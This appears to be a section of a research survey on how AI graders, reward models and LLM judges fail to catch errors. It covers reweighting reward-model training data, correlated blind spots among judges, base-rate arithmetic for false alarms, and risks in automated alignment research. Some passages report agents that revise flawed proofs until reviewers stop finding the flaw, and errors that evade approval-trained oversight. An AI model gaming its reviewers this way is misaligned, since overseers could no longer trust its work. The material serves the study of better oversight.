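Some methods for retraining reward models improve benchmark scores without making the models better at finding errors. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, kept the same preference pairs but changed how much each one counted. They sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model and measured how its loss on each training pair varied with its loss on each part of RM-Bench. This gives a matrix $\hat\chi$ that estimates how giving a pair more weight would change the benchmark losses. If $d\mu$ is the desired change in those losses, the new weight of pair $j$ is

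$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

They tried a simple target for the whole benchmark and a finer one that treats each subject separately. The last two columns give rough estimates, in standard deviations, of how much correctness and a more elaborate style each add to the reward gap, calculated the same way as for the Skywork model earlier.

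| Training data | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Effect of correctness | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.56 | 0.43 |

With the simple target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style and fell by 14.0 points when the correct one did. Accuracy on pairs with the same style hardly changed, so the reward model relied much less on style but was no better at telling right from wrong. Fein and colleagues got a similar result by subtracting a length direction from the score. The researchers also used RM-Bench to set the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on other tests.

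The simple target had a serious side effect. On harmless questions that only sound dangerous, accuracy fell from 96% to 52% when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which a full answer had rightly beaten a short refusal.

Malik and colleagues' comparison of preference datasets is still the clearest evidence that retraining can help reward models detect subtle errors. However, the data that helped with factual errors made the models worse at rejecting off-topic answers.

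### From diagnosis to remedy

The right remedy depends on why the grader misses the errors. Comparing its scores for flawed answers, their clean originals and versions with harmless edits can usually narrow down the cause.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Paired discrimination rises sharply when the grader sees the source | Supply the relevant passages and require citations | Errors that the source doesn't cover |
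| Missing knowledge | The underlying model gets the fact wrong when asked directly | Look the fact up, run a program, or use a more knowledgeable model | True claims rejected because the search found no support |
| Biased labels | The underlying model knows the fact, but raters often chose the flawed answer | Have people check facts with sources or a critic, then retrain | Invented problems that end up in the labels |
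| Criterion too lenient | The area under the ROC curve is high, but the grader flags few flawed answers | Move the cut-off itself instead of asking for strictness in the prompt | More correct answers flagged |

The criterion takes the least work to check, because a developer can draw the ROC curve from existing scores. It matters only for graders that accept or reject answers, not for scores used in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

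Missing evidence and missing knowledge can look alike because a source helps with both. If the answer depends on a particular document, such as a patient's record, general knowledge can't replace it. If the fact is widely published, a more knowledgeable model may be enough, and using one avoids the risk of relying on an incomplete database.

Biased labels are the most expensive problem to fix, so it makes sense to fact-check and relabel a few hundred pairs before paying for a full retraining. If fact-checking rarely changes which answer wins, the labels are probably not the main cause. If it often does, the retrained reward model should be tested on flawed answers that were not in its training data, using pairs in which both answers have the same style.

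## What test results show about systems more capable than their graders

A grader that does well on planted errors still has to grade answers nobody has labelled, and some may come from a system that knows more than the people who wrote the test. Suppose a grader catches 90% of the planted errors. Its developer can expect it to catch about 90% of the new system's errors only if

- the test's authors knew about the kinds of error the system makes
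- the system's errors are about as easy to catch as the planted ones
- training has not already removed the errors the grader catches and left the ones it misses
- the grader does not tend to make the same mistakes as the system

### Planted errors and real ones

Test authors can plant only errors they understand. A pharmacist who doesn't know about a dangerous drug interaction can't write a mutant that leaves out the warning, and may even use an answer without the warning as a clean parent. A grader that correctly flagged the missing warning would then be marked as raising a false alarm.

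Experts do make mistakes like this. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review of FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's set of 350 advanced mathematics problems. After an AI-assisted check and a human one, Epoch revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had twelve language models judge whether pieces of chip-design code met their specifications. There was only one piece that all twelve got wrong, and its specification turned out not to match the reference code.

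Real errors can also be harder to catch than planted ones. For 42 chip designs, Mahmud compared bugs that language models had made while writing the code with single planted changes, such as a swapped operator. The twelve grader models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%), about three times as many as the 9 of 504 planted bugs they missed (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both tests, so strictness doesn't explain the difference. Malik and colleagues also found natural errors harder for reward models. Most of Mahmud's real bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, so the comparison doesn't show how well graders would catch a stronger system's bugs.

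Some wrong answers have none of the faults that a grader's designers thought to check for. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a system that answers questions by querying databases and uses a confidence score to decide whether to show each answer. The score combines agreement among repeated answers with checks for faults such as nonexistent tables and numbers that appear in no query result. A model that misreads the question can still pass these checks if it writes a valid query on real tables and reports the result accurately. On 1,534 test questions, the score separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.62, and nearly all of that separation came from the agreement among answers rather than the checks. The system also withheld about 36% of the correct answers.

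Realistic errors are harder to insert in more advanced material. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that errors inserted into research mathematics can be too strange to occur in practice, and that language models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, because either may change only a couple of symbols.

### Stronger systems make less obvious errors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Stronger models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

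Nobody had trained these models against the graders, so errors can become harder to catch just because the system has improved. Training against a grader makes this worse by changing the mix of errors, and revision can have a similar effect without any training. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system in which some agents write proofs and others review them. When the writers can't repair a flawed argument, they sometimes keep revising it until the reviewers can no longer find the flaw.

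*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that graders can appear to miss more errors from stronger models partly because of how strict the pass mark is. Among wrong programs, the share that passed a fixed set of basic tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Reward models seemed to have the same problem with maths. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, but the larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong. When Iyengar adjusted the cut-off so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce.

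This adjustment requires a sample of answers that someone knows to be correct. Such a sample may be hard to get for a system more capable than its graders.

### Shared blind spots

Developers often use several graders in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This works less well if the graders make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is roughly

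$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The effective number for these three judges is 1.4, so agreement among all three is not much stronger evidence than the verdict of one. Adding weaker judges with different errors to make a panel of eleven raised the effective number to 3.8, but the panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

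*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three frontier judges overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Even that overlap could be more than chance would produce. If two judges were each wrong on a fifth of the items and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of items and at least one on 36%, an overlap of 11%.

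A developer can look for some shared blind spots by asking the grader to do the task itself. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier judge praised a bug in the handling of touching intervals. It solved that task in only one of three attempts, and its own answers contained variants of the same bug. A smaller judge solved the task all three times and was not misled by the bug. Three attempts are very few, but testing the frontier judge on all the tasks cost only about 15 pence.

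### When errors are rare

Even a grader that catches real errors as well as planted ones can produce mostly false alarms, because a capable system makes few errors. If a share $\pi$ of answers contain an error, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. Suppose 2% of 10,000 answers contain an error, and the grader has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 120 of the 200 flawed answers and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones, so only about one flag in five is right.

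The next table shows what happens if the same grader becomes more or less strict while its sensitivity stays at $d' = 1.9$, assuming a reviewer needs half an hour to check each flag.

| False-alarm rate | Errors caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23 | 10 | 70% | 17 hours |
| 1% | 67 | 98 | 41% | 82 hours |
| 5% | 120 | 490 | 20% | 305 hours |
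| 20% | 171 | 1,960 | 8% | 1,065 hours |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% catches 51 more errors but takes 760 more hours, or about 15 hours for each extra error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the error is, since 15 hours is reasonable for a fatal dosage but far too long for a wrong date in an aside.

If the system improves until only 0.2% of its answers contain errors, only about 1 in 43 of the original grader's flags is correct. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start dismissing correct flags too. Reducing false alarms increases the share of correct flags much more than catching more errors does. At the original error rate of 2%, catching 90% of errors instead of 60% raises that share only from 20% to 27%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises it to 71%.

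In Mahmud's results, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct code. If 2% of designs had bugs, only one in thirty of its flags would be right. Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5% of the bugs and rejected only 1.8% of the correct code, so about half of its flags would be right at the same bug rate.

An AI checker's error flags can be reliable in other settings. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI checker compared AI-written proofs with human ones and flagged 29 as wrong. Two experts confirmed 26 of the errors. The other three flags arose because the human proof covered a case that the statement did not ask for.

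Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because someone has to search the answers that the grader passed. If a sample of 18 passed answers contains no errors, the true error rate among all passed answers could still be as high as 15%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 answers without an error. Estimating misses from the kill rate instead can give the wrong count, because the grader may catch a smaller share of real errors. If reviewers confirm 120 errors and assume that the grader catches 60%, they will conclude that 80 remain. If the grader catches only 30% of real errors, 280 remain.

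### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for studying how people or models can check work that is hard for them. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth combines law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and described the errors in the others. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, but Recchia and colleagues still set aside 97 of the 319 because neither clinician had chosen the official answer.

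Some errors occurred naturally, including all those in the main medical dataset, where GPT-4 wrote the answers. Others were deliberate, such as those in the solutions to the science questions, which experts, most with PhDs, revised so that the flawed solutions might fool a non-expert with internet access.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows how often the best model and the human experts correctly described a known error.

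| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for bad reasons | 40% | 26% |

On the medical exam questions, a single clinician flagged 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the correct ones. The best model did far better, but the questions come from a public dataset, so its training data may have included some of the answers.

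The last row matters most for overseeing strong systems. Both models and people found it much harder to identify bad reasoning when the conclusion was right. But experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so some of the low scores may reflect ambiguity.

Detecting an error was also easier than describing it. On the science questions, GPT-4o separated correct from flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at describing the error. The ranking of models also varied by subject, with o3 leading in medicine, science and programming and the Claude models doing well in law.

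These differences make the datasets useful for testing oversight methods. In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Labelled errors let researchers check whether the winner exposed a real flaw or made a persuasive but false argument, which they can't tell from the judge's accuracy alone. They can also check critiques by comparing each complaint with the known flaw. Such experiments need a judge weaker than the system it oversees and experts who know more than both, so they only imitate the case in which nobody knows the answer.

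### Undetected mistakes in automated research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider what this could mean if AI agents take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. They assume the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, but they worry about tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding whether a laboratory honesty test predicts honesty after release.

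If developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any that reviewers have learned to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents could also produce more work than people can check carefully, or arguments that no person can follow.

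Sound papers can together lead to a false conclusion. Ten papers may each suggest that a new model is safe, but if they all depend on the same doubtful theory of how models work, they provide much less evidence than ten independent results. In many fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here developers might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

This argument is a prediction, not a measurement of errors in existing research. Its strength depends on how much of the work people misjudge and how much checking can improve.

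### How far better checking can help

A grader may still be able to judge a more capable system, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in olympiad mathematics in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*. Balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for a small open model to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest gap given the difference in size. Another small model found all but 3 of 140 errors when given 12 specialised prompts, although the researchers had tuned the prompts on those same proofs. Some of the prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so the researchers built a separate voting scheme to reduce false alarms.

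But checking can be hard. In Zhou and colleagues' study, balanced accuracy on hard maths problems levelled off at around 65% even as the checkers got stronger. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that judges mostly err by missing flaws in solutions to problems they could not solve themselves.

Splitting the work into smaller pieces can help graders find errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, which divides a proof into parts, has one model propose errors in each, and has another check whether the errors are real. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. In another case, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof,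 but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. These cases show that a better procedure can find errors that ordinary AI review misses, but not what share of errors it finds.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting a task into pieces will work as well for judgements about safety. Some pieces will still be hard to judge, and someone has to combine uncertain results that may share the same flaw.

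Experts and tools can also catch more errors. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of another set of OpenAI results and found no remaining confirmed substantive errors. It recommends combining formal proof checking, human reconstruction, independent reuse and public correction. A formal checker can determine whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that is the statement they meant.

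Graders are improving too, but more on some kinds of error than others. In Mahmud's tests, eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, and the better graders were better mainly because they rejected correct code less often. Using a larger model or more reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected correct code more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, and letting Haiku reason for longer did not change its accuracy.

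Missing steps are a clearer exception. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested judges on solutions that each had a required computation deleted. Judges still accepted 78–99% of them, and the largest judge accepted 95%, more than one of the smaller judges did. Some of these acceptances are reasonable, because a reader can often infer the missing step. The largest judge flagged 29% of solutions with invented facts and only 2% of intact ones, so it was not accepting everything.
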